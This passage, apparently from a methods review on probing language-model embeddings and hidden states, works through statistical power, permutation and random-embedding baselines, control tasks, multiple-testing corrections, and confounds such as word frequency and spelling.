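A new word with label y and vector x = yμ + z is classified correctly if y(w·x) is positive. For a fixed w, this quantity is normally distributed with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖, so the accuracy is Φ(w·μ / ‖w‖). In high dimensions, ε is almost perpendicular to μ. This makes w·μ about m² and ‖w‖² about m² + d/n, which gives

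accuracy ≈ Φ(m² / √(m² + d/n))

With 4,096 dimensions and 240 training words, d/n is 17.1. For m = 1.5, m² is only 2.25, so 12% of the squared length of w comes from the concept and the rest is noise. The expected accuracy is 70%, far below the ceiling of 93%.

| m | Ceiling | 240 training words | 2,400 training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 84% | 59% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 87% |
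| 2 | 98% | 81% | 95% |

In the running example, a concept with m = 0.75 would score about 55%, which is below the 56% threshold. The test would miss it more often than not, even though a classifier using the right direction would label 77% of the words correctly. A score near chance is therefore weak evidence that the matrix doesn't encode the concept.

When d/n is much larger than m², the accuracy depends on m²√(n/d). Halving the distance between the class means then requires 16 times as many training words for the same accuracy, so testing for a subtle concept may require more words than the language has.

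### The effective number of dimensions

Real word vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Let v be the variance within each class along the concept direction, and let a = ‖μ‖/√v be the separation measured in standard deviations. Repeating the derivation gives

accuracy ≈ Φ(a² / √(a² + d_eff/n)), with d_eff = (sum of squared variances along all principal directions) / v²

If all the variances are equal, d_eff equals d. Otherwise, squaring the variances makes the low-variance directions contribute very little. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and 0.01 in each of the other 3,996. The large variances contribute 100 to the sum and the small ones only 0.4, so d_eff is about 100 for a concept along one of the high-variance directions. With a = 1.5 and 240 training words, the expected accuracy is 92%, almost at the ceiling.

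The effective dimension is smaller than d only if the concept lies along a direction in which words vary a lot. For a concept with the same a along one of the low-variance directions, d_eff is about one million, and the mean-difference classifier is 51% accurate. Rescaling all principal directions to equal variance would bring d_eff back down to 4,096 and raise the accuracy to 70%. There are too few labelled words to estimate these variances, but the rest of the vocabulary can be used instead. A ridge classifier with a weak penalty also does part of this rescaling.

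### When only some of the words carry the concept

A list may also contain words that don't belong to the concept, or whose vectors don't reflect it. Hai and Li studied a similar problem with texts. When every text explicitly mentioned a demographic group, their probes had an AUC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 texts mentioned one, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

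Their theory explains most of this drop. Let α be the share of texts with an explicit mention, and suppose the probe recognises each mention perfectly. For a pair of texts, one from each class, the probe ranks them correctly if at least one contains a mention, which has probability α(2 − α). Otherwise it has to guess. The best possible AUC is therefore

½ + α(2 − α)/2

or 0.755 for α = 0.3. They attribute the remaining gap to the limited number of training texts.

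If a share α of the concept words in a list can be recognised perfectly and the others look just like comparison words, neither AUC nor balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + α)/2. If α is 60%, the maximum is 80%, even with a nonlinear classifier and unlimited training words.

Adding doubtful words to lengthen a list can therefore do more harm than good. If someone doubles both lists, but the new concept words are no different from comparison words, the distance between the class means is halved. When d/n is large, making up for this would take about 16 times as many words, and doubling the lists provides only twice as many.

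Hai and Li also calculate that with 300 texts, even a perfect separation is hard to detect when fewer than about 5% or 6% of the texts contain a mention. They recommend calling a null result in this range "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

### Learning curves from real models

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how the number of labels affects probes on the hidden states of 20 language models. They used between 32 and one million labelled examples for each of six tasks. In one task, the probe had to distinguish true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a person had served in.

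With few labels, the AUC was close to 0.5 for all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. As the number of labels n grew, the error, defined as 1 − AUC, fell towards a floor E∞ that was lower for larger models. A simple curve described this well:

error = E∞ + (0.5 − E∞) · n₀/(n + n₀)

n₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from chance to its floor. A probe that reads every layer had an n₀ of 8,200 on the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 on the one with 72 billion.

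With 240 labels, the number in the running example's training set, the fitted curves give an AUC of about 0.51 for the smallest model and 0.72 for the largest. With a million labels, the measured AUCs were 0.82 and 0.94. Someone with only 240 labels could easily have concluded that the smallest model doesn't encode whether these statements are true.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a test on word embeddings. A logistic regression on a single layer, which is closer to the concept classifier, approached its floor with fewer labels than the all-layer probe in every model family. Wu and Wei also built their datasets to be difficult. On several public datasets, where the label can be predicted from the words alone, a probe was near its ceiling with 32 examples. Sutton and Cristianini's results with GloVe show that obvious concepts in word embeddings can be similarly easy to classify.

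To see whether more words would help, one can train on 60, 120, 180 and 240 words and plot the held-out accuracy. If the curve is still rising at 240, the score depends as much on the length of the list as on the matrix.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a test for something the procedure should find. If the procedure misses it, a null result for the concept of interest is uninformative.

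In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) searched a language model, Gemma-4-31B, for traces of options it had rejected. The model read the rules of a small symbolic maze and chose between two actions. A probe then had to tell which of two states on the rejected branch led to a reward. It was right 47.9% of the time, no better than guessing. However, Sion had required in advance that a probe score 80% at identifying the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates, and it scored only 39.9%. Sion therefore classified the result for the rejected branch as inconclusive.

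The control's accuracy rose from 39.4% with about 218 training mazes to 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852, compared with 8.3% for guessing. With a larger dataset and a layer chosen for the control task, it reached 88.6% on new mazes. The probe for the rejected branch still scored only 52.1% (p = 0.18).

This second null result is more informative because the procedure had passed its control by then, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Sion considered a final test with about 600 new groups of mazes and decided against it. If the true accuracy was about 52%, the test would have had only a 35% chance of detecting it.

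Distinguishing singular from plural nouns would be a natural positive control for word embeddings, using lists of the same length and the same folds and penalties. But it may be too easy, because a procedure that scores 98% on plurals could still miss a concept whose class means are much closer together.

In an artificial control, the experimenter can make the difference between the two groups of words as small as they like. They shuffle the labels of the real words, add a small vector μ to the words now labelled as concept words, subtract μ from the others, and run the whole procedure. Repeating this with different lengths of μ shows how large a shift the test can detect 80% of the time. Several directions are worth trying, because a shift of the same length is easier to detect in directions where the vectors vary little.

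Sion's study also shows that the chance level can be higher than it first appears. Sion originally planned to count a pair of mazes as correct only if the probe got both right, and to compare the result with 25%. But the correct answer always switched between the two mazes, so a probe that gave opposite answers without any information about the maze would get both right half the time. In a simulation of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion corrected the test before collecting the data. The same mistake is possible with matched words such as "aunt" and "uncle" if a pair counts as correct only when both words are classified correctly.

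### Testing many concepts

Someone who tests 35 concepts that the matrix doesn't encode should expect one or two to pass at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 83%.

The **Bonferroni correction** divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 35 concepts and a level of 0.05, a concept's p-value must be at most 0.05/35, or 1/700, to count as significant. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so each test needs at least 699 shuffles.

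With exactly 699 shuffles, a concept fails if even one shuffled score reaches the true one. With 9,999, up to 13 may reach it.

Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive. When the aim is to find candidates for further study, it may be enough to limit the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/35, and passes the first k concepts. With 99 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.01, which is the threshold for k = 7, so either at least seven concepts pass or none do. The procedure is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

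The two corrections can give quite different results. Hai and Li ran 216 tests, covering 24 combinations of model and attribute at nine values of α. Of these, 162 were significant at the 5% level before correction, 159 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and 109 after Bonferroni.

### Testing many settings on one list

When someone tries many settings on the same word list, the **maximum statistic** usually gives a less strict threshold than Bonferroni. They run every setting on each shuffle and keep only the highest score from that shuffle. They then compare the best score on the unshuffled data with these maxima.

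This method accounts for how similar the settings are. If the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the 5% threshold is about 56% for a single setting and about 60% for the best of 20 independent settings. If the 20 settings are similar enough to behave like three independent ones, the threshold is about 58%. Bonferroni would require about 60% in both cases. If some settings have a much wider null distribution than others, the scores should be standardised first, because otherwise the noisiest settings determine the threshold.

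Researchers need the same correction when they choose the best layer of a model. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe at every second layer and reported the highest AUC on the test set, which ranged from 0.733 to 0.802 across the four models. As a check, they also trained probes on shuffled labels and got an AUC of 0.488, averaged over all layers.

The right comparison for the best layer's AUC would be the best layer's AUC in each of several hundred shuffles, not an average over layers. With 200 independent test statements and meaningless labels, AUC has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The best of 15 independent layers would then have an average AUC of about 0.57, even though the mean over layers would be 0.50. Real layers resemble each other, so the best one would tend to score somewhat lower. The reported AUCs are too high for the choice of layer to explain them, but an AUC of 0.58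 could have looked convincing next to 0.488.

### Is accuracy a weak test statistic?

Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, argue that classification accuracy is often a poor way to test whether two groups differ. In their simulations, tests based on accuracy detected differences less often than tests that compare the groups directly. They suggest this is because accuracy can take only a limited number of values, it ignores how far a word is from the boundary, and part of the data is always held out of training.

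A direct test for word vectors, with no folds or classifier, could compute the squared distance between the two class means from all 300 words and compare it with the same distance after shuffling the labels. In the spherical Gaussian model, if the concept is weak and dimensions far outnumber words, five-fold cross-validated accuracy needs about 1.27 times as many words as this test for the same power. Part of the difference arises because cross-validated accuracy ignores the similarity between words in the same fold, and the rest because it reduces each score to right or wrong.

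Training on half the words and testing on the other half needs √π, or about 1.8, times as many words as the direct test. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) proved this ratio for high-dimensional Gaussian data in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing*. They see the result as a partial defence of using accuracy, since the ratio stays constant as the number of dimensions grows. They also proved that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above chance by a fixed amount, the power of the permutation test approaches 100% as the sample grows.

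AUC recovers some of the lost power because it uses the order of the scores. On a separate test set with normally distributed scores, detecting a weak effect takes about two-thirds as many words with AUC as with accuracy.

The direct test has disadvantages too. The distance between the means depends mostly on directions in which the vectors vary a lot, so the test can miss a concept in a low-variance direction that a well-tuned classifier would find. It also doesn't estimate how many new words a classifier would get right, which is what most readers want to know. Researchers can reasonably use the direct test to detect a concept and held-out accuracy to measure the size of the effect, as long as they make that choice before seeing the results. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value would be another case of multiple testing.

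## Comparing against random embeddings and random word lists

A permutation test keeps the real word vectors but shuffles their labels. Other baselines replace the vectors with random ones, or the concept words with an arbitrary list. For a list of distinct words, all of these have an expected held-out accuracy of 50%, so adding the other baselines to a permutation test tells us less than it may seem to. They are most useful for finding faults in the procedure, and some can reveal faults that a permutation test misses.

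### Five baselines

| Baseline | What it keeps from the real test | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian vectors | The words, labels and folds | Everything the model learned |
| Gaussian vectors with the real mean and covariance | Also the overall shape of the cloud of vectors | Any grouping of words by meaning |
| The matrix of an untrained model | The tokenizer, and the way word vectors are built from tokens | The effect of training |
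| Real vectors reassigned among words | The exact set of vectors | The link between a word and its vector |
| Random word lists | Real words with their own vectors | The shared meaning of the list |

The simplest baseline gives each word 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution. The draws should have the same standard deviation as the real coordinates, because the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the vectors.

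Random vectors can imitate the uneven spread of real ones if they are drawn from a normal distribution with the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the whole vocabulary. Each word gets the vector m + Lz, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ and z contains 4,096 independent standard normal numbers.

Matching the covariance affects measurements such as cosine similarity, though it doesn't change the expected held-out accuracy. The cosine similarity of two independent isotropic Gaussian vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If nearly all the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the standard deviation is about 0.1. A similarity of 0.1 is therefore about six standard deviations from zero under the isotropic baseline, but only about one under the covariance-matched baseline.

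The embedding matrix of an untrained model usually contains independent random numbers, so for single-token words this baseline is the same as the first. The two baselines differ for words made of several tokens and for hidden states in deeper layers.

### Reassigning vectors is the same as shuffling labels

Suppose word i has vector xᵢ and label yᵢ. Reassigning the vectors gives word i the vector x_π(i), where π is a random reordering of the 300 words. The classifier uses only the pairs of vectors and labels, which are now (x_π(i), yᵢ). These pairs are the original 300 vectors with the 300 labels in a random order. Label shuffling produces the same thing, so reporting both as separate evidence counts one test twice. The same restrictions also apply. If "angry" and "angrily" must share a label in the permutation test, their vectors must move together here.

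Drawing the replacement vectors from the whole vocabulary instead gives the 300 words the vectors of 300 random tokens, so the classifier has to separate two random samples of the vocabulary. This is the same as the random-word-list baseline.

### What random vectors can expose

With distinct single-token words, random vectors must score 50% on average if the procedure is sound. A score of 84% would point to a leak, such as selecting dimensions before splitting the words into training and test sets. Shuffling the labels would also reveal that leak, if the dimensions are selected again after each shuffle.

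Duplicates are different. Suppose one entry in five has an exact duplicate elsewhere in its own list. With five folds, the duplicate of a held-out word is in the training part about 80% of the time, and the classifier then almost always gets the held-out word right. If every distinct word has one random vector, accuracy is about

0.2 × 0.8 × 100% + 0.84 × 50% = 58%

Free label shuffling does not reveal this, because it gives the two copies different labels about half the time. The copies therefore lower the classifier's accuracy as often as they raise it, and the shuffled scores still average 50%.

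Shared word pieces cause a larger effect. Suppose 45 of the 150 concept words consist of a stem and the token "ness", no comparison word contains that token, and all other words are single tokens. We give every token a random vector and average the two vectors of each "ness" word. A difference-of-means classifier will recognise almost all the held-out "ness" words, because the "ness" vector is also part of 36 training words. It will put nearly all other words in the comparison class, because the "ness" vector also moves the boundary towards the concept side. The classifier therefore gets about 30% of concept words and 100% of comparison words right, a balanced accuracy of 65%, even though the vectors encode nothing about meaning.

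Keeping word families in the same fold doesn't prevent this, because "sadness" and "kindness" belong to different families. If the real matrix scores 70% on such a list, that score should be compared with the random baseline of 65%. Restricting both lists to single-token words brings the random baseline back to 50%.

The same mechanism makes untrained networks surprisingly good at some tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper describes a similar result with a language model. A randomly initialised BERT, an older model that reads whole sentences, produced vectors for 300 film reviews, and a probe used them to predict whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy. A likely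 reason is that an average of random token vectors still reveals which tokens a text contains, so a probe can learn to associate "awful" with negative reviews even though the network is untrained.

The paper recommends testing every finding against a randomised version of the same network, and lists several variants, each suited to a different question. One variant, a random rotation of all the vectors, is useless for the word test because it doesn't change the predictions of an L2-penalised classifier on unscaled coordinates.

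*What are They Thinking?* treats a sharp drop in accuracy on randomised embeddings as a sign that a probe relies on information in the embeddings. That inference is sound, but the information may be something other than the concept. The same limitation applies to tests with shuffled labels.

### Ten word lists and a thousand random ones

Sutton and Cristianini ran two of these baselines in their study of ten psychological word lists, an early example of the whole test. They trained on half of each list and tested on the other half.

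The random-embedding baseline kept GloVe's vocabulary but replaced every vector with independent standard normal numbers. With these vectors, the ten lists scored between 49.4% and 50.6%. The random-word-list baseline ran the same classification on the real vectors, using 1,000 lists of 400 words drawn at random from the vocabulary. It was run for three embedding algorithms, the third being fastText, a relative of word2vec.

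| Vectors | Ten real lists | Random lists, average | Random lists, best of 1,000 | Best AUC of a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 49.4–50.6% | 49.6% | 57.0% | 0.566 |
| GloVe | 88.4–93.7% | 50.0% | 54.7% | 0.574 |
| word2vec | 87.4–92.3% | 49.8% | 54.5% | 0.576 |
| fastText | 88.6–96.6% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 0.562 |

No random list scored close to a real one, so Sutton and Cristianini report a p-value below 0.001 for every list and algorithm. The lowest fastText score, for the list of emotion words, is doubtful. That list has identical results for word2vec and fastText on all five measures, which looks like a copying error. Without it, the lowest fastText score is 91.7%.

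With 400 test words and independent answers, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of 1,000 random draws should be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 58%. The Gaussian vectors came close to this, but fastText reached only 51% because its classifiers for random lists rejected almost every word. They accepted 0.7% of the list members and 0.6% of the outside words, which kept their accuracy near 50%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and the best AUC was about the same for all four kinds of vectors, so AUC is the safer measure for comparing a concept with random lists.

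All the random lists also had 400 words, but the list of family words had only 54, and scores vary more for shorter lists. With 54 test words, the best of 1,000 random lists could score about 72%. The family list scored 88.4% on GloVe, so the conclusion still holds, but the random lists should have been as long as the list under test.

### Common words against rare ones

The comparison words are a more serious weakness. Sutton and Cristianini drew them uniformly from the vocabulary, so a rare surname or a misspelling was as likely to come up as "house". The concept words came from the psychologists' lists, and Sutton and Cristianini describe them as common. The classifier could therefore have separated common words from rare ones.

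Word frequency alone could produce a high score. Suppose the vocabulary has 400,000 entries and every word on the list is among the 20,000 most common. A classifier that accepts exactly those 20,000 words accepts all the list members and wrongly accepts 5% of the outside words. Without learning anything about anger or family, it reaches a balanced accuracy of 97.5%, which is higher than any score in the table.

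Neither baseline can rule out that the classifier used word frequency rather than meaning. Gaussian vectors carry no information about frequency, so a classifier scores 50% on them whichever one the original classifier used. The random lists came from the same vocabulary as their comparison words, so there was no frequency difference for the classifier to use. Beating the random lists shows only that the concept words aren't a random sample of the vocabulary, which is true of almost any list a person writes. Only random lists of words as common as the concept words would have tested the frequency explanation.

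The scores are inconclusive. On GloVe, accuracy was highest for "relativity", a loose collection of 632 words such as "area", "bend" and "exit", and lowest for the much more coherent family list. That fits the frequency explanation, but the relativity list also had almost twelve times as many training words. On fastText, the family list scored highest.

In a second experiment, Sutton and Cristianini trained all three algorithms on the same copy of Wikipedia. fastText had the highest AUC on eight of the ten lists. The same mismatch in frequency affected all three algorithms, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with 50%. But fastText by default builds a word's vector partly from sequences of its letters, which gives "happy" and "happily" similar vectors. The splits didn't keep such forms together, so part of fastText's lead may be due to spelling.

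### Random vectors for the words of a novel

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) used a random-embedding baseline on words in context. They labelled each of 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". They trained a logistic regression on BERT's 768-dimensional final-layer vectors for 3,561 of the tokens and tested it on the remaining 1,527.

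The control replaced every vector with numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the real coordinates, 0.5355. The probe scored 94% on the real vectors and 47% on the random ones.

The gap of 47 points exaggerates what the probe learned. "Others" makes up 70.1% of the tokens, so a classifier that always gives this answer easily beats the control. The control did worse because Bei and colleagues weighted the classes equally in training, which leads a classifier without information to guess the rare categories far too often. The average accuracy over the five categories is more informative, at 83% for the real probe compared with 20% for guessing.

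The control also removed information about word identity, not only the knowledge under study. Each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the control probe's input didn't show that two occurrences of "he" were the same word. The real probe's input did, which may explain much of that probe's success. About 60% of the character tokens are pronouns. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words, and 11 of the tokens are "for". A table listing each word's usual label would do well on such data without modeling the narrative.

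A fairer baseline would give each distinct word one random vector and use that vector wherever the word occurs. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned individual words in the causality category, and for future work they propose a baseline that uses only parts of speech.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the problem of memorised words by randomising the labels instead of the vectors. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word in a text. They constructed a control task by drawing a random tag for each distinct word and applying it at every occurrence in both the training and the test text, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout.

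The control tags have no relation to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang define **selectivity** as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means that the probe does much better on real tags than on arbitrary ones that it had the same opportunity to memorise.

The experiments tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the meaningless control tags. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its greater flexibility improved accuracy almost entirely on the control tags. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its score on the control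 tags to 64.0% but its score on the real tags only to 97.0%.

Selectivity can also distinguish between vectors that give a probe nearly the same accuracy. The linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. Its selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer but 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe could read a word's identity much more easily from the untrained network, and probably relied on that identity more.

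This method doesn't transfer to a list of distinct words. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can score on a control task only to the extent that test words also occur in training:

ceiling = share of test words seen in training + chance accuracy on the rest

In the running example, no test word occurs in training, so the ceiling on control-task accuracy is 50%. A control task is therefore equivalent to another shuffle of the labels, and selectivity is the held-out accuracy minus 50 points. Reporting a selectivity of 20 adds no information to an accuracy of 70%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes a control task as random labels for the inputs and takes high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property, but it omits that the method depends on words recurring in both the training and test data.

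*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each distinct word a random tag, then uses these tags to relabel the training, validation and test sets.

Probes can exploit recurring positions as well as recurring words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when it is patched into another run. States from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

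A word list can also have recurring items if it contains several forms of each word. To measure how much the classifier gains from related forms, one could label each word family by coin toss, split its members across folds, and see how far accuracy rises above 50%. Accuracy should return to about 50% when each family stays within a single fold.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks, even where words recur. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags of words seen in training and guess the most frequent tag for the others.

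*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that two baselines gave conflicting results. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the baseline with a random model had shown it to be the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe, not the vectors, can contribute to success on a control task.

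### Orthogonality for real and invented concepts

Random baselines have also been central to a dispute about the geometry of the output matrix. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent concepts that contain other concepts, as "animal" contains "mammal". They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They then estimated a vector for each category from the rows for its words in Gemma-2B's output matrix.

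Their theory starts from what a concept vector should do. Adding the "animal" vector to the model's final vector should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between mammals and birds. This requires all animal words to have the same inner product with the "animal" vector. It follows that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal":

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

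They also predicted that the vectors of sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. Their plots showed both patterns.

For these predictions, Park and colleagues whiten the matrix before taking inner products. They subtract the mean row and multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. With the ordinary inner product, the perpendicularity disappeared.

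*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* critiques an earlier version of this work. It runs the original code on five invented categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and finds the same perpendicular directions and simplices. Joy and sadness also look perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The patterns appear even when random numbers replace the trained output matrix.

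Their explanation is that whitening and high dimension produce these patterns by default. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular vectors e₁ to e₆ of length 1. We invent a category that contains the first three tokens and a subcategory that contains only the first, and represent each by its mean:

p = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3, c = e₁

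Then c·p = 1/3 and p·p = 1/3, so p·(c − p) = 0. The subcategory fits the theory perfectly even though it is meaningless. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors can't all be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of only 1/√2048, or 0.022, so the result still holds approximately.

Finding a simplex is weak evidence, because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in thousands of dimensions almost never do. The plots of words clustering at the corners are weak evidence as well, because Park and colleagues drew them with the same words they had used to estimate the vectors. When a category has fewer words than the embedding has dimensions, a neat cluster is as uninformative as a perfect training score.

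### Shuffled and split data

Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category in one of several controls in the conference version of their paper. The cosine was then far from zero. We should expect this if the category vector c and the parent vector p are unrelated, because when they are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine between p and c − p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't produce the reported pattern; the subcategory's words must also belong to the parent category, as they do in the invented example.

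In another control, Park and colleagues shuffled the rows of the output matrix among the tokens but kept the WordNet categories, and the perpendicularity remained. They acknowledge that set inclusion alone can explain this, and they derive the perpendicularity for random vectors in an appendix. The result on complete word sets is therefore not evidence that the model encodes the hierarchy.

They then weakened the inclusion by estimating each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosines fell to around −0.2 with shuffled rows but stayed close to zero with the real rows. The size of the drop follows from the invented example. If the parent category has N words with perpendicular unit vectors, c·p is still 1/N on average, but p·p rises to 1/(0.7N) because p is now the mean of fewer vectors. The expected cosine is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the subcategory,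 and −0.19 when it has three times as many.

This answers part of the critique. The real rows must contain a component that the words of a category share and that persists when the sample changes. The controls don't answer the objection to the simplices, which would appear for any set of categories.

The most convincing result comes from the experiment closest to testing a concept classifier. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where 1 means full membership and 0 means none. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also averaged about 0. An invented category can have perfect geometry on the words used to define it, but its vector can't be used to identify its other words.

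Meaningless directions are nearly perpendicular, so finding that concept directions are correlated can be more informative than finding that they are perpendicular. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares 28 semantic scales with human ratings of words. If the scales were perpendicular, each principal component would explain 3.6% of the variance, but the first three explained far more. The projections of words onto the scales also correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

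Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchical geometry is real but attribute it to a simpler cause, which is that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They prove that, under mild conditions, this alone makes the leading components of word2vec vectors separate broad categories first and finer ones later. In a small tree of organisms, the second component separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They find the same order in word2vec vectors and in the output matrix of Gemma-2B.

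Their result suggests adding a non-random baseline by running the same test on word2vec or GloVe vectors. A language model's embedding matrix can score higher on a concept than every random baseline and still score no higher than these vectors, which are computed from word co-occurrence.

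## Checking whether the classifier reads frequency, spelling or some other property

Suppose the concept words in the running example are more common than the comparison words, with a mean log frequency one standard deviation higher. If log frequency follows a normal distribution in both lists, a classifier that uses only frequency can get 69% of the words right, almost the same as the 70% that looked convincing in the permutation test.

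None of the tests so far would show that the classifier is reading word frequency instead of the concept. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels or random vectors would still average about 50% accuracy. Random word lists would help only if their words were as common as the concept words, which they were not in Sutton and Cristianini's study.

Besides frequency, concept words may differ from comparison words in length, capitalisation, part of speech, or typical letters and suffixes. They may also share a broader topic, since a list of anger words is also a list of emotion words. Small differences can add up. If the lists differ by 0.3 standard deviations in each of five independent properties, a classifier can reach only 56% accuracy using any one of them, but 63% using all five.

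### What the vectors encode about spelling

GPT-J's embedding matrix encodes information about spelling, even though the model receives token numbers rather than letters. GPT-J is an older open model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, MW and JB trained one linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to recognise tokens that begin with it. They then predicted a token's first letter by choosing the letter whose probe direction had the highest cosine similarity to the token's vector. This was right for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with 96.7% when they prompted the model for the letter.

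The probes were scored on all 46,893 alphabetic tokens, including any used for training, so the figure may be slightly too high. But memorisation can't explain it, because a linear classifier can't fit most arbitrary labellings once there are more than two tokens per dimension, and here there are more than 11. Linear probes could also detect a token's length, capitalisation and leading space, with varying success.

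Some of the spelling information in token embeddings comes from the way words are used. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small language models on ordinary web text and on a version with each vocabulary item replaced by a fixed random string. This kept the grammar and meaning but removed any link between a word's spelling and its use. They then trained nonlinear probes to detect whether a token contained a given letter. For models that used whole words as tokens, accuracy was 61.2% with the ordinary text and 50.0% with the altered text. These models' vectors had apparently encoded letters only because spelling and usage are related in English, as in words ending in "-ing". A classifier trained to recognise a letter may therefore be detecting grammar, and one trained to recognise a concept may similarly be detecting a suffix.

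Newer models may encode less spelling in a linear form. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tried to predict individual letters from the input embeddings of four models with about seven or eight billion parameters. Nonlinear probes identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but did steadily worse on later letters. A linear classifier could not extract the letters at all. The contrast with GPT-J may be due to the models, or to the test, which used held-out tokens and excluded those with fewer than five letters. Short tokens seem to be easier. In one of Sato and Sasano's models, the letter probes were right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more.

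A property can only inflate the concept score if the classifier can learn it from a few hundred words. To test a property, one can draw 300 random words, label them by that property, such as common or rare, and run the usual procedure. If the classifier scores 85% for frequency and 51% for first letters, frequency is more likely to be inflating the concept score.

### Matched comparison words

The most direct remedy is to pair each concept word with a comparison word that does not express the concept but has the same part of speech, capitalisation and number of letters, and about the same frequency. The best frequency counts come from the model's own training text, but this is rarely public, so researchers usually have to use a large web corpus instead. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces, so a token's position in such a vocabulary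 also roughly indicates its frequency.

Sato and Sasano measured how much matching tokens by length changes a probe's accuracy at detecting letters. A ten-letter token is more likely to contain an "e" than a three-letter one, so a probe can do well by detecting length. When tokens with and without the letter had the same distribution of lengths, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J, from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 69.1% to 67.1% for BERT. Length therefore accounted for 10% to 13% of the accuracy above chance, and most of the letter information remained.

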